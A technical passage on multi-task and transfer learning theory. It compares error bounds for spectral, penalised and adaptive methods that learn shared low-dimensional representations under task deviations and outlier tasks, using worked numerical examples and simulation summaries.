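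Regression noise partly cancels in the same way. In the running example, each column of N has length about √(d/n_S) = 0.32, nearly a third of the length of the corresponding coefficient vector. The Frobenius norm of N is 7.07, as large as σ_k(W). But the errors of different tasks are independent and point in different directions, so the largest singular value of N is only about √(d/n_S) + √(T/n_S) = 0.54. The noise therefore rotates the subspace by an angle whose sine is about 0.08.

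AdaptRep's bound does not account for this cancellation, so adding source tasks cannot reduce its term for learning each task's deviation. The spectral bound has no such term, which leaves little reason to prefer fewer source tasks with more examples each.

How far the deviations turn the subspace depends on how many directions they cover. Their contribution is at most of order √(k/T) ‖D‖_2, which gives these values for 500 deviations of length 0.1:

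| Deviations | Largest singular value of D | Bound on the turn | Its square |
|---|---|---|---|
| All along one direction | 2.24 | 0.32 | 0.1 |
| Spread evenly over 10 directions | 0.71 | 0.10 | 0.01 |
| Each along a direction of its own | 0.10 | 0.014 | 0.0002 |

In an appendix, Tian and colleagues bound the error on source task t, measured as the length of the error in its coefficient vector, by the order of

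√(dk/(n_S T)) + √(k/n_S) + √(k/T) ‖D‖_2 + ‖δ_t‖,

or √(d/n_S) if that is smaller. This formula and those below omit logarithms and treat the noise variance and the lengths of the coefficient vectors as constants, here set to 1. The first two terms come from N. The last is the task's own deviation. This version covers deviations as Chua and colleagues and Duan and Wang define them. The rest of the theory uses the subspace distance h, and for coefficient vectors of length 1 it is reasonable to compare h = 0.1 with δ_0 = 0.1.

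### The lower bound

For tasks within subspace distance h of a common centre, the lower bound on the coefficient error is of order

min( √(dk/(n_S T)) + √(k/n_S) + h, √(d/n_S) ).

More precisely, for any method, some set of tasks satisfies the assumptions and gives an error this large on at least one source task with probability at least 1/10. The theorem requires d to be at least 2k and T to be slightly larger than k. Squaring the terms separately allows comparison with excess risk under identity covariance and changes the total only by a constant factor. In the running example with h = 0.1, the squares inside the sum are 0.002, 0.001 and 0.01, and the single-task rate is 0.1.

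The proof uses Fano's inequality, which limits how reliably any method can pick the true model from a list of candidates. With n examples, two coefficient vectors at distance r are hard to tell apart if n r² is small, and picking one out of M candidates requires n r² to be at least of order log M. The number of well-separated candidates that fit in an m-dimensional ball grows exponentially with m, so the error in learning m unknown numbers from n examples is at least of order √(m/n).

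Tian and colleagues apply this argument to separate parts of the problem:

- If the learner knows the subspace but not one task's weights, there are k unknowns and n_S relevant examples, which gives √(k/n_S).
- If all tasks share an unknown subspace, it takes about dk numbers to specify, and all n_S T examples are relevant. This gives √(dk/(n_S T)).
- If the learner knows the central subspace but not one task's deviation from it, there are about d unknowns within a ball of radius h. Only that task's own examples help, so the error is at least of order h or √(d/n_S), whichever is smaller.

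In the last case, h appears without any sample size because other tasks provide no information about this task's deviation, and the task's own examples help little until there are more than about d/h² of them, which is 100,000 when d = 1,000 and h = 0.1. At that point, single-task regression does equally well.

The upper bound for the spectral method has the same form, except that it multiplies h by the smaller of √k and the ratio of the largest to the smallest singular value of the deviations. Tian and colleagues conclude that the method is optimal when this ratio is bounded by a constant, that is, when the deviations are about equally strong in every direction they cover. Their proof also requires the deviations to cover at least k directions. If they all lie along one direction, the ratio is 1 because there is only one nonzero singular value, but the bound on how far the subspace turns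 is √k times the length of the deviations.

### The methods compared

Tian and colleagues also put the known guarantees into a common form. The table below gives them as squared errors on the worst source task, with values for the running example. The penalised joint fit, another of their methods, lets each task's subspace move away from the centre but penalises it for doing so.

| Method | Bound on the squared error | h = 0 | h = 0.01 | h = 0.1 |
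|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single-task regression | d/n_S | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Joint fit, frozen representation | k²d/(n_S T) + k²/n_S | 0.03 | – | – |
| Method of moments | k²d/(n_S T) + k/n_S | 0.021 | – | – |
| AdaptRep | min(k²d/(n_S T) + k²/n_S + kh√(d/n_S), d/n_S) | 0.03 | 0.062 | 0.1 |
| Duan and Wang's method | min(k²d/(n_S T) + k²/n_S + k²h², k²d/n_S) | 0.03 | 0.04 | 1.03 |
| Penalised joint fit | min(k²d/(n_S T) + k²/n_S + kh², d/n_S) | 0.03 | 0.031 | 0.1 |
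| Spectral, deviations along one direction | min(dk/(n_S T) + k/n_S + kh², d/n_S) | 0.003 | 0.004 | 0.1 |
| Spectral, deviations spread evenly | min(dk/(n_S T) + k/n_S + h², d/n_S) | 0.003 | 0.0031 | 0.013 |
| Lower bound | min(dk/(n_S T) + k/n_S + h², d/n_S) | 0.003 | 0.0031 | 0.013 |

The method of moments is Tripuraneni, Jin and Jordan's estimator, which averages y² x x^T. Dashes mark guarantees that assume the tasks share a representation exactly.

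In simulations with exact sharing, d = 50, k = 5 and 100 examples per task, Tian and colleagues varied the number of tasks from 10 to 190. The joint fit, the penalised joint fit, Duan and Wang's method and the spectral method had very similar errors, although the spectral method's bound is smaller by up to a factor of k. The extra factor in the other methods' bounds is therefore probably a weakness of their proofs. With 190 tasks, the penalised fit and Duan and Wang's method took around 500 seconds, while the spectral method took less than 30.

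The spectral method has a weakness of its own, because it begins with a separate regression for each task. With 80 inputs and 100 examples per task, the nominal squared error of one regression is 0.8, but the exact value for Gaussian inputs is 80/19, or about 4.2. In this setting, the spectral method did worse than the joint fit, which avoids these noisy regressions, when h was small.

In these simulations, AdaptRep was slightly better than single-task regression at small h and became worse as h grew. This is weak evidence against the method, because Tian and colleagues used the published code's default settings, while the method's theory requires settings that depend on the radius.

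### Transfer to a new task

To learn a new task, the learner keeps the estimated subspace, fits k weights to the n_T target examples and applies the same correction step. If every source task's subspace is within h of the target's, the error in the target's coefficient vector is at most of order

min( √(dk/(n_S T)) + √(k/n_S) + c h, √(d/n_T) ) + √(k/n_T),

where c is the same multiplier as before, somewhere between a constant and √k. The corresponding lower bound is

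min( √(dk/(n_S T)) + h, √(d/n_T) ) + √(k/n_T).

The two agree when c is a constant and each source task has at least as many examples as the target, because √(k/n_S) is then no larger than √(k/n_T).

In the running example with h = 0.1 and c = 1, the squared terms of the upper bound sum to 0.018 and those of the lower bound to 0.017. With c = √k, the upper bound is 0.108. For a least favourable target, AdaptRep's bound is 0.467, close to the single-task rate of 0.5. AdaptRep's bound reaches the single-task rate at a radius of about 0.11, while the spectral bound reaches it at about 0.70 if c = 1 and at about 0.22 if c = √k.

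The transfer bounds also help in the few-shot case, because they require n_T to exceed d only to guarantee that the error is never worse than the single-task rate. Without that guarantee, Tian and colleagues need only a constant times k target examples, since the subspace estimate does not depend on the target data and the target regression has just k unknowns. They give the resulting bound for the penalised joint fit, and its square is about 0.23 with 100 target examples. The same argument for the spectral method gives 0.11 if the deviations are spread out, about the same as for a learner that is given the central subspace.

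The factor √k cannot be removed in general, because small errors that are hard to detect in any one source task can add up in the target. To derive the term √(dk/(n_S T)) in the proof of the lower bound, Tian and colleagues move each of the k features by r/√k in the same direction. A source task that uses one feature changes by only r/√k, but a target that weights all the features equally changes by r.

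The same construction applies to h, although the published lower bound does not use it. Suppose the source tasks have coefficient vectors e1 to e10, with 50 tasks per vector and unlimited data. The central subspace could be the span of these vectors, or the span of e1 + 0.1u, ..., e10 + 0.1u, where u is an unknown unit vector perpendicular to all ten. Each source task is within 0.1 of both subspaces, so the source data contain no information about u. A target in the second subspace that weights the ten features equally has a component of √10 × 0.1 ≈ 0.32 along u.

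Only the target data can reveal that component, so for a least favourable target the smallest possible error is at least of order

min( √k h, √(d/n_T) ).

With 2,000 target examples, its square is about 0.08 here. This matches the spectral upper bound with c = √k, so the method is optimal in the worst case even without the condition on the deviations. For a target with random weights, the contributions along u mostly cancel, and their average square is 0.01, or h². So 0.018 is a fair estimate for a typical target or for well-spread deviations, but not for every target.

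### Why AdaptRep's bound is larger

Much of the difference comes from a single kind of term. For identity covariance, AdaptRep's bound on the error from learning the target's deviation is σδ_0√(d/n_T), which can also be written as

√(δ_0² × σ²d/n_T).

This term is the geometric mean of two other errors. A learner that keeps the central subspace and ignores the deviation has an error of at most δ_0², and a learner that ignores the source tasks has an error of σ²d/n_T. Under identity covariance, the term is therefore never smaller than the lesser of the two. In the running example it is 0.071, compared with 0.01 for ignoring the deviation and 0.5 for ignoring the source tasks. Even the best possible estimate of a deviation known to have length at most 0.1 would reduce the 0.01 only to about 0.0098.

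The source phase has a similar term, 0.032, the geometric mean of 0.01 and the source tasks' single-task rate of 0.1. For a least favourable target, the theorem multiplies this term by k, giving 0.32, which is most of AdaptRep's 0.467.

The comparison changes when the inputs have unequal variances. Ignoring the deviation can then cost up to ‖Σ‖δ_0², and AdaptRep's bound on learning it is σδ_0√(tr Σ/n_T). The latter is smaller than both alternatives when

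σ√(tr Σ/n_T)/‖Σ‖ < δ_0 < σd/√(n_T tr Σ).

Such radii exist whenever tr Σ is less than d‖Σ‖, which is true unless all the eigenvalues of Σ are equal. Neither paper makes this comparison, but it follows from the formulas.

For example, suppose ten input coordinates have variance 1 and the other 990 have variance 0.01, as in the construction where frozen training fails. The range is then about 0.1 to 5. At δ_0 = 1, ignoring the deviation adds up to 1 to the error, ignoring the source tasks adds 0.5, and AdaptRep's term is 0.10.

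The advantage comes from the option of learning the deviation in some directions and ignoring it in others. Suppose a learner fits the deviation only along directions whose variance exceeds a threshold v. There are at most tr Σ/v of these, so fitting them costs at most σ² tr Σ/(v n_T). Ignoring the rest costs at most δ_0² v. The best threshold balances the two costs, and their sum is then

2σδ_0√(tr Σ/n_T),

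which is AdaptRep's term up to a factor of 2. In the example, this learner would fit the ten high-variance coordinates at a cost of 0.005 and ignore the rest at a cost of at most 0.01, for a total of 0.015. When all variances are equal, the threshold can only include every direction or none, which leaves the two simple choices.

The optimality result of Tian and colleagues is consistent with this, because they assume that the eigenvalues of Σ lie between fixed constants. Under that assumption, unequal variances can improve AdaptRep's term only by a constant factor. When the variances differ greatly, the optimal dependence on the radius is still unknown.

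### Benchmarks for exact sharing

Two results from 2026 give sharper rates for h = 0. Cai and colleagues showed that a spectral estimate based on whitened regression coefficients achieves the best possible rate for the subspace when the input covariances are well conditioned. Let λ_k = σ_k(W)²/T be the average squared weight that the source tasks place on the weakest of the k directions. The squared sine of the largest angle is then of order

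d/(λ_k n_S T) + d/(λ_k² n_S² T),

up to a maximum of 1. When the tasks use all directions evenly, λ_k is 1/k and the rate becomes

(dk/(n_S T)) (1 + k/n_S).

This rate goes to zero as the number of tasks grows, whereas the bound based on Wedin's theorem always includes a squared error of k/n_S. The difference matters when the target has far more data than each source task. With 50,000 source tasks of 10,000 examples each and a target with 100,000 examples, the Wedin bound on the target's squared error is about 0.0011 and the new bound is 0.00012.

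The improvement is much larger when one direction is rare. In an example from Cai and colleagues, all but one of the tasks have coefficient vector e1 and the last has e2, so λ_k is 1/T. With d = 1,000, T = 500 and n_S = 10,000, the earlier upper bound on the squared sine is about 50, which is uninformative because a squared sine cannot exceed 1. The new rate is 0.105, almost the same as the single-task rate of 0.1, as expected when only one task contains information about e2.

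If the source tasks use the subspace's directions evenly and n_S T is at least d n_T, learning the subspace adds no more to the target's error than fitting the target's k weights does. In the running example, n_S T is 5,000,000 and d n_T is 2,000,000, so there is enough source data.

The other result concerns computation. In *Near-optimal and Efficient First-Order Algorithm for Multi-Task Learning*, Ding, Du and Fang provide a gradient method for the nonconvex joint fit of B and the weights. Starting from small random values, plain gradient descent first brings B and W close to a global optimum. The method then adds the penalty

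(1/8) ‖B^T B − W W^T‖_F²,

which keeps the two factors balanced while they converge. When d exceeds T and the condition number of the true coefficient matrix is treated as constant, the average squared error on the source tasks is of order σ²dk/(n_S T) after a number of steps that grows only logarithmically. This is optimal up to logarithms and smaller by a factor of k than earlier bounds for methods that minimise the squared loss directly. For Gaussian inputs, the theorem needs on the order of dk examples per source task, which is 10,000 in the running example.

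The factor k remains when this method transfers to a fixed target. Its bound is then of order dk²/(n_S T) + k/n_T, which is 0.025, compared with 0.008 for the spectral method. For an average target, this method's bound is 0.007.

Both results assume that all coefficient vectors lie in one k-dimensional subspace, so neither theorem applies as stated when h is above 0. Better subspace estimates would have limited benefit, because a typical target's deviation would still contribute about h² to the error. In the running example, this exceeds the error from learning the subspace when h is above about 0.045.

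When h is above 0 and there are no outlier tasks, Tian and colleagues show that every local minimum of the frozen joint fit, followed by the correction step, satisfies the same error bound as the global minimum. This bound includes a term √k h. A descent method therefore has the same guarantee at whichever local minimum it reaches, but the result does not bound how many steps it needs to get there.

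## Learning when the radius is unknown and some tasks do not fit

AdaptRep's target phase takes the radius δ_0 as an input, but a learner can rarely estimate δ_0 well. The correction step at the end of the spectral method does not need δ_0. The idea behind that step is easiest to see in Duan and Wang's simpler problem of estimating many Gaussian means.

### Many Gaussian means

Each of m tasks supplies n observations from a Gaussian distribution with variance 1, and the learner wants to estimate each task's mean. All but a fraction ε of the means lie within δ of a common value. The rest, the outliers, can be anywhere. (From here on, ε means this fraction, not the small variance in the earlier example.) The learner knows neither δ nor ε.

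A task's own average x̄_j has an expected squared error of 1/n. Pooling all the tasks reduces this to 1/(mn) if the means are identical, but adds up to δ² if they are not. Duan and Wang choose an estimate θ_j for each task and a centre c together, to minimise

Σ_j [ ½(x̄_j − θ_j)² + λ|θ_j − c| ].

For a given centre c, the best θ_j is x̄_j moved towards c by λ, or all the way to c if x̄_j is less than λ away. Statisticians call this soft thresholding. With c = 0 and λ = 0.5, averages of 0.3, 0.8 and 5 become 0, 0.3 and 4.5.

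A squared penalty, which corresponds to the classical James–Stein estimator, shrinks every distance by the same proportion. If it halved them, the three averages would become 0.15, 0.4 and 2.5, leaving the first estimate just short of the centre and the third far from its own data. The unsquared penalty moves no estimate by more than λ.

This limit explains why one value of λ works for every radius, so the learner does not need to know the radius. λ only has to exceed the noise in the averages, which is about 1/√n for one task and larger by a factor of about √(log m) for the noisiest of m tasks. If δ is well below λ, every average lies within λ of the centre, and all the estimates equal the pooled mean. If δ is large, each estimate still lies within λ of its own average, so its error remains of order 1/√n, up to the √(log m) factor.

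Duan and Wang prove that the mean squared error over all tasks is, up to constants and logarithms, at most

1/(mn) + min(δ², 1/n) + ε/n.

No method can improve on this by more than a constant and a logarithmic factor, even if it knows δ and ε. With m = 100, n = 25 and no outliers, the bounds are as follows:

| Method | δ = 0.05 | δ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Each task's own average | 0.04 | 0.04 |
| Pooled mean | 0.0029 | 0.2504 |
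| Unsquared penalty | 0.0029 | 0.0404 |

The figures set all constants to 1, which makes the method look better than it is. The smallest penalty the theorem allows here is about 4.4, over twenty times the noise in an average. At δ = 0.5, a penalty that large would make the method pool every task and could give a squared error of 0.25. In their regression experiments, Duan and Wang therefore choose the multiplier in λ by cross-validation, which needs no separate estimate of δ.

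The penalty also limits the influence of outliers on the centre. An average more than λ from c pulls on it no harder than one exactly λ away, so a fraction ε of outliers can shift the centre by only about ελ. By contrast, a single outlier 1,000 away would shift the pooled mean of 100 tasks by 10. With 5 per cent outliers, the term ε/n is 0.002, nearly all of it the outliers' own error. The other tasks' squared error rises by only about ε²/n, or 0.0001.

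The bound holds for every pair (δ, ε) that correctly describes the tasks. Suppose 99 task means are 0 and one is 1. If no task counts as an outlier, the smallest possible δ is 0.5 and the bound is 0.0404. If the task with mean 1 counts as an outlier, δ is 0, ε is 0.01 and the bound is 0.0008. The smaller bound applies even though the learner does not identify the outlier.

### From a common mean to a common subspace

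Duan and Wang extend this idea to a general framework, ARMUL (adaptive and robust multi-task learning). Each task has its own coefficient vector θ_t, and an unsquared penalty λ‖θ_t − γ_t‖ pulls it towards a prototype γ_t. The prototypes can be one common vector, a few cluster centres or, for shared representations, vectors B w_t in a common subspace. They set λ to a multiple of √(d/n_S), the size of the error in a single-task regression.

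The guarantee for subspaces is weaker than the one for means. It assumes no outliers and an n_S of at least order kd (10,000 in the running example). It also requires a penalty k times larger, so the guaranteed fallback is k²d/n_S = 10 rather than the single-task rate of 0.1. Duan and Wang treat k as a constant, which hides this difference. In their simulations, with 30 tasks, k = 3 and a cross-validated penalty without the factor k, the method matched the frozen joint fit at small radii and never did worse than single-task regression.

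Tian and colleagues apply the penalty as a separate last step. The learner first fits the task within the learned subspace, which gives the vector B̂ŵ. It then re-fits all d coefficients by minimising

(1/(2n)) ‖y − Xθ‖² + (γ/√n) ‖θ − B̂ŵ‖,

with γ a multiple of √(d + log T). If the sample covariance is the identity, this is soft thresholding in d dimensions. The solution starts from the ordinary least-squares estimate and moves towards the subspace fit by γ/√n, or all the way if the two are closer than that.

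In the running example, least squares on one source task misses the true vector by about 0.32. Suppose γ/√n = 0.35 and the learner has found the central subspace accurately. For a task with a residual of 0.1, the least-squares and subspace fits are about 0.33 apart, so the correction returns the subspace fit, with a squared error of about 0.01. If the task's coefficient vector has length 1 and is perpendicular to the subspace, the subspace fit is close to zero and has a squared error of 1. The correction then moves the least-squares estimate only a third of the way towards the subspace fit, giving a squared error of about 0.16, compared with 0.1 for least squares alone.

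"Never worse than single-task learning" therefore holds only up to a constant factor. In the example, the guarantee allows a squared error up to (0.32 + 0.35)², or about 0.44. Lowering γ would tighten this limit, but tasks that fit the subspace would then keep part of their regression noise.

The protection also requires enough data. For a general sample covariance with smallest eigenvalue ρ, the correction can move the estimate by up to γ/(ρ√n). With fewer than d examples, ρ is zero and this movement has no limit, which is why the fallback requires more than d examples. A target task with 100 examples has no protection from a bad subspace, though it can still benefit from a good one.

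Inputs with very unequal variances cause a similar problem even when data are plentiful. Kim (2026), in *Multi-task Linear Regression without Eigenvalue Lower Bounds*, notes that Duan and Wang's bound for tasks with similar coefficient vectors contains a factor 1/ρ². If some inputs have variance 1 and others 0.01, that factor is 10,000. Kim replaces the length of θ_t − γ_t in the penalty with the root-mean-square difference between the two vectors' predictions on the task's own inputs. The fallback guarantee of a prediction error of order d/n then holds for any ρ, and the penalty level still depends on neither δ nor ε. The learner benefits from related tasks only if their input covariances are also reasonably similar. Kim proves the result for tasks near one common vector and does not extend it to a common subspace.

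### The penalised joint fit

Tian and colleagues use the correction after two different ways of learning the subspace. One is the spectral estimate. The other is penalised empirical risk minimisation, the penalised joint fit of the earlier comparison. It chooses a centre B and each task's subspace B_t and weights w_t together, to minimise the average over tasks of

(1/(2n_S)) ‖y_t − X_t B_t w_t‖² + (λ/√n_S) ‖B_t B_t^T − B B^T‖_2.

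The penalty is again unsquared. When the coefficient vectors have comparable lengths, λ is a multiple of √(k(d + log T)), so λ does not depend on h.

When a fraction ε of the source tasks are outliers with arbitrary data, the bound on the squared error of the other tasks gains a term

ε²k³d/n_S.

In the running example this term is 100ε². Five outliers among the 500 tasks add 0.01, and sixteen add about 0.1, as much as the whole single-task rate. The theorem also requires ε to be below a small multiple of k^{-3/2}, and k^{-3/2} is only 3 per cent here. The corresponding term in the lower bound, ε²k²/n_S, is smaller by a factor of kd, or 10,000. Tian and colleagues report that, for a large family of penalties, a penalised fit cannot avoid the dependence on d. It is not yet known which method is optimal when there are outliers.

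The joint fit is not convex, and its guarantee for local minima is weaker when there are outliers. Without outliers, every local minimum of the frozen fit satisfies the bound after correction. With outliers and a finite penalty, Tian and colleagues prove this only for local minima where each non-outlier task's fitted subspace is close to both the centre and the task's true subspace. Even with very few outliers, the distance to the centre must be at most about 0.1 and, with identity covariance, the distance to the true subspace at most about 0.7. A learner cannot check the distance to the true subspace, so the result mainly supports starting from a good initial estimate. Tian and colleagues conjecture that no bad local minima exist anywhere.

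The spectral estimate needs a different defence, because a singular value decomposition gives long vectors more weight. Before the decomposition, the method shortens the longest single-task estimates to a common length, which the learner sets using an upper bound on ε. In one simulation, Tian and colleagues generated 98 tasks that shared five features exactly and two outliers with much longer coefficient vectors. Summed across the tasks, the squared length along each shared direction was about 131, while each outlier's squared length was about 150. Without shortening, the two outliers could have displaced two of the five features.

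With 2 per cent outliers, only the penalised fit and the spectral method still beat single-task regression on the other 98 tasks. ARMUL did not, although Duan and Wang had found that it handled 20 per cent outliers. This may be because their outliers were about as long as the other coefficient vectors, whereas these were nearly five times as long.

Shortening limits the damage from outliers but does not remove it. When the upper bound on ε is accurate, the squared bound for the spectral method gains a term of order kε, which more data per task does not reduce. In the running example, this term reaches the single-task rate at five outliers.

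### Choosing the number of features

The methods so far take k as given. Tian and colleagues also estimate it. They divide the matrix of single-task estimates by √T and count the singular values above a threshold, which is a multiple of √((d + log T)/n_S) when there are no outliers. In the running example, each of the ten shared directions has a scaled singular value of about 0.316 if the tasks use them evenly. The multiplier of 0.5 from their simulations gives a threshold of 0.159 and the correct count, but a multiplier of 1 would give a threshold of 0.317, and the method might find no shared features.

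They prove that the count is correct with high probability if h is small compared with √(d/n_S), the multiplier is suitable and n_S is at least of order k(d + log T). For larger h, their bounds are no better than the single-task rate, which the correction guarantees whatever the estimate of k.

Huang, Feng and Ying (2025), in *Robust and Adaptive Spectral Method for Representation Multi-Task Learning with Contamination*, instead keep every singular direction whose singular value exceeds a threshold, including directions that come from outliers. Their method fits weights for all of these directions and then applies the same correction. It does not shorten the estimates or take k or ε as an input.

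Thresholding may keep too many directions, but the ones it discards contain little of the shared subspace, however large or numerous the outliers are. Adding outliers to the matrix can only increase the total squared length along any direction, so if a direction falls below the threshold with the outliers included, the other tasks' estimates must also be weak along it. Each extra direction gives every task one more weight to estimate, which adds 1/n_S to the task's error when the noise variance is 1. If a method instead keeps exactly k directions, large outliers can displace shared features.

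For coefficient vectors of length 1, Huang and colleagues' bound on the squared error of a source task that is not an outlier is of order

k*/n_S + dk/((1 − ε) n_S T) + k/n_S + c²h²,

or d/n_S if that is smaller. As before, c lies between a constant and √k, depending on how the deviations are spread. The number k* is at most k plus the number of outliers, and at most k plus the number of directions that the outliers span. The factor 1 − ε appears because only the remaining tasks help to locate the shared subspace.

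The next table gives the bounds for the running example with h = 0, assuming the remaining tasks still use all ten features evenly. No bound in the table exceeds the single-task rate of 0.1.

| Method | 1 outlier | 5 outliers | 25 outliers | 400 outliers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Penalised joint fit | 0.030 | 0.040 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Spectral, k fixed, estimates shortened | 0.023 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
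| Spectral with threshold, unrelated outliers | 0.0041 | 0.0045 | 0.0066 | 0.052 |
| Spectral with threshold, outliers spanning at most 10 directions | 0.0041 | 0.0045 | 0.0051 | 0.013 |

### A target at its own distance

For a new task, Huang and colleagues use two distances. The source tasks that are not outliers lie within h of the centre, and the target's subspace lies within h_0 of it. The bound on the target's squared error is of order

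k*/n_T + h_0² + dk/((1 − ε) n_S T) + k/n_S + c²h²,

or d/n_T if that is smaller. The source distance h affects how accurately the learner finds the centre, while h_0 determines how well the centre suits the target. Closely related source tasks can therefore help a target that differs from them moderately. With h = 0.01, h_0 = 0.1, c = 1 and no outliers, the bound in the running example is 0.018, compared with 0.5 for learning alone.

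Outliers harm the target more than they harm the source tasks, because the target has fewer examples from which to estimate the extra weights. The bound rises to 0.031 with 25 unrelated outliers and to 0.23 with 400. If the target had only 100 examples, the weights for 25 extra directions would alone add 0.25 to the bound.

### Simulations with up to 80 per cent outliers

Huang and colleagues simulated 100 tasks and raised the share of outliers from 0 to 80 per cent in steps of 5. In one setting, each task had 150 examples and 80 inputs, the related tasks shared ten features, and the outliers spanned ten other directions with coefficients about ten times as large. The threshold method had a lower error than single-task regression at every share of outliers. They also ran the spectral method of Tian and colleagues with the true values of k and ε. Once about 10 per cent of tasks were outliers,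 its subspace fit had a much higher error than single-task regression, and the correction only reduced the error to the single-task level.

When the outliers spanned 65 directions instead of ten, the threshold method kept more and more of them, so its advantage shrank but did not disappear. The threshold method ignored very small outliers, but shortening the estimates did harm once such outliers made up more than half of the tasks, because it cut the related tasks' estimates down to the outliers' length.

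*Robust Multi-Task Learning for Principal Component Analysis* (2026) reports a similar pattern when each task's data reveal several directions at once. With 20 related tasks and up to 25 Gaussian outliers, the errors of the two pooled estimates rose sharply, while the robust method's error stayed below that of single-task learning.

In Huang and colleagues' simulations, the related tasks always shared their subspace exactly, so h was 0. The experiments test robustness to outliers thoroughly, but not whether the method adapts to an unknown distance between the related tasks.

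### Does the threshold adapt to h?

The theory leaves the same question open, because the threshold in the theorem contains h. For coefficient vectors of length 1, it is a multiple of

√((d + (1 − ε)T)/(n_S T)) + (c/√k) h √(1 − ε).

The first term covers regression noise and the second covers the deviations. A learner who does not know h cannot compute this threshold. Huang and colleagues recommend dropping the second term and choosing the multiplier of √((d + T)/(n_S T)) by cross-validation, though they fixed it at 2.5 in their simulations. They justify dropping the term by arguing that the method helps mainly when h is small. The two thresholds agree up to a constant factor if h is small enough for noise to dominate, but for larger h the theorem does not cover the threshold without the second term.

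In the running example, the practical threshold is 0.043, well above the largest scaled singular value of the noise, 0.024, and well below the 0.316 of the shared directions. Suppose h = 0.1 and all the deviations lie along one extra direction. That direction has a strength of 0.1, so the practical method keeps it as an eleventh feature. Fitting one more weight adds 0.0001 to each source task's error but removes an error of 0.01. The theoretical threshold would do worse here. Its constant must be large enough to put it at four times the combined strength of the noise and deviations, or about 0.5. This is above 0.316, so the method would discard the shared features too and achieve only the single-task rate.

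If each task instead deviates in its own direction, those directions have a strength of only about 0.004, and the practical threshold correctly excludes them. Leaving out h therefore does no harm in either case.

A poorly chosen multiplier can do more damage. With a multiplier of 1, the threshold would be 0.017, and by standard random matrix theory about 120 directions of pure noise would exceed it. A target with 2,000 examples would then have to fit about 130 weights, and the error from fitting them would be 0.065 instead of 0.005. With a multiplier of 3, the threshold would be 0.052, and the method would lose any feature that only one source task uses, since its strength is 0.045. A similar loss occurred in Huang and colleagues' simulations when 80 per cent of the tasks were outliers. Only 20 related tasks remained to cover ten features, and the number of directions kept fell slightly.

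The best threshold also depends on the target's sample size, which the formula leaves out. By the earlier rule for widening a frozen representation, an extra direction helps an average target if its squared strength exceeds 1/n_T. With 2,000 target examples, the strength must exceed 0.022, so any real deviation clearly above the practical threshold is useful. With 100 examples, the strength must exceed 0.1, and the practical threshold would admit directions that increase the target's error.

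Cross-validation on the source tasks is not enough to make this choice, because it measures how much error an extra weight adds with n_S examples rather than n_T. It can also favour the wrong tasks, since if 80 per cent of the source tasks are outliers, the average validation error mostly measures how well the representation fits the outliers.

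## Guarantees for nonlinear models

The guarantees so far are for tasks whose labels are a linear function of the inputs plus noise. Chua and colleagues also prove a theorem for general predictors and apply it to logistic regression and neural networks with one hidden layer. The theorem covers a method that keeps AdaptRep's two phases but replaces the radius with a more general limit on how far adaptation may move a model.

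### The general theorem

Write p for all the parameters of a model, the representation and final weights together, and g_p for the predictor they define. If the learner may change p by any c in a set C, the predictors within reach of p are

A(p, C) = { g_{p+c} : c in C }.

The learner may change a starting point p_0 by an element of C_S for each source task and by an element of C_T for the target. In the source phase, it chooses the p_0 that gives the lowest average loss when each source task uses the best predictor obtainable by a change in C_S. As in the linear case, the theorem assumes an oracle for this step. In the target phase, the learner runs m steps of projected gradient descent from p_0, keeping the change within C_T.

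The loss must be convex in the prediction, with a slope of at most 1. With probability at least 1 − α, the excess risk, averaged over target tasks, is then at most of the order of the sum of these errors:

optimisation: H s² + s √((G² + H² s²)/m)

estimation: (1/α) (Rad_T + b/√n_T)

representation: (1/(αν)) (Rad_S/T + b/√(n_S T)) + ε

Here s is the length of the longest change in C_T. G and H bound the first and second derivatives of the predictor with respect to its parameters, and b bounds the loss of always predicting zero. Rad_T and Rad_S measure how flexible the predictors within reach are, and ν and ε describe how well the source tasks cover the target tasks.

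The optimisation error is the gap in training loss between the model that gradient descent finds and the best model within reach. The estimation error arises because the learner judges models by their loss on n_T examples instead of their expected loss. The representation error is the error that even the best predictor within reach of p_0 would have. It arises because the learner had to find p_0 from finite source data.

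The factor 1/α comes from Markov's inequality, which is a crude way to turn a bound on an average into one that holds with high probability. At 95 per cent confidence this factor is 20, whereas the corresponding factor in the linear theorem, log(1/α), is about 3. The figures below omit the factor 1/α, so they make the general theorem's bound look tighter than it is.

### Rademacher complexity

Rad_T and Rad_S are Rademacher complexities. For a class F of functions and n random inputs, the definition is

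Rad_n(F) = E sup_{f in F} |(1/n) Σ_i ξ_i f(x_i)|,

where each ξ_i is +1 or −1 with equal probability. The complexity measures how closely the best function in the class can match a sequence of coin flips. A class that matches coin flips well can also fit label noise, so a low training loss says little about its performance on new data. If F contains a single function with values of ±1, the complexity is about 0.8/√n, or 0.018 for 2,000 examples. If F can produce any pattern of ±1, it is 1.

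For linear functions whose coefficient vector has length at most δ_0, the best match points along the average of ξ_i x_i, and the complexity is about

δ_0 √(tr Σ/n).

This is the earlier formula for the noise that a deviation can absorb, with σ replaced by 1. In the running example with δ_0 = 0.1 and n = n_T, its value is again 0.071. For other models, Chua and colleagues expect Rad_T to behave like the diameter of the fine-tuning set C_T divided by √n_T, so this diameter replaces the radius.

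On the source side, one starting point has to serve all n_S T coin flips, but each task can choose its own change to match its own n_S flips. Rad_S/T therefore behaves like

(complexity of the starting points)/√(n_S T) + (diameter of C_S)/√n_S.

As in the linear theorem, more source tasks reduce only the first part.

The general theorem gives slower rates than the linear one because it does not use the curvature of the squared loss. The term for fitting ten weights to 2,000 examples is σ²k/n_T = 0.005 in the linear bound and √(k/n_T) = 0.071 in the general bound. Halving this term in the general bound takes four times as much data, rather than twice as much.

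### What diversity assumes

For linear models, task diversity is a condition on the singular values of W. The general theorem needs a condition that makes sense for any predictor. For a starting point p, let the gap of a task be the excess risk of the best predictor within its reach. The source tasks are (ν, ε)-diverse if, for every starting point the learner might choose,

average gap over target tasks ≤ (1/ν) × average gap over source tasks + ε.

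If ν is large and ε is small, a starting point that suits the source tasks must also suit the targets. Tripuraneni, Jordan and Jin's definition compares gaps in a similar way, but it bounds the gap for the worst target and keeps the representation fixed.

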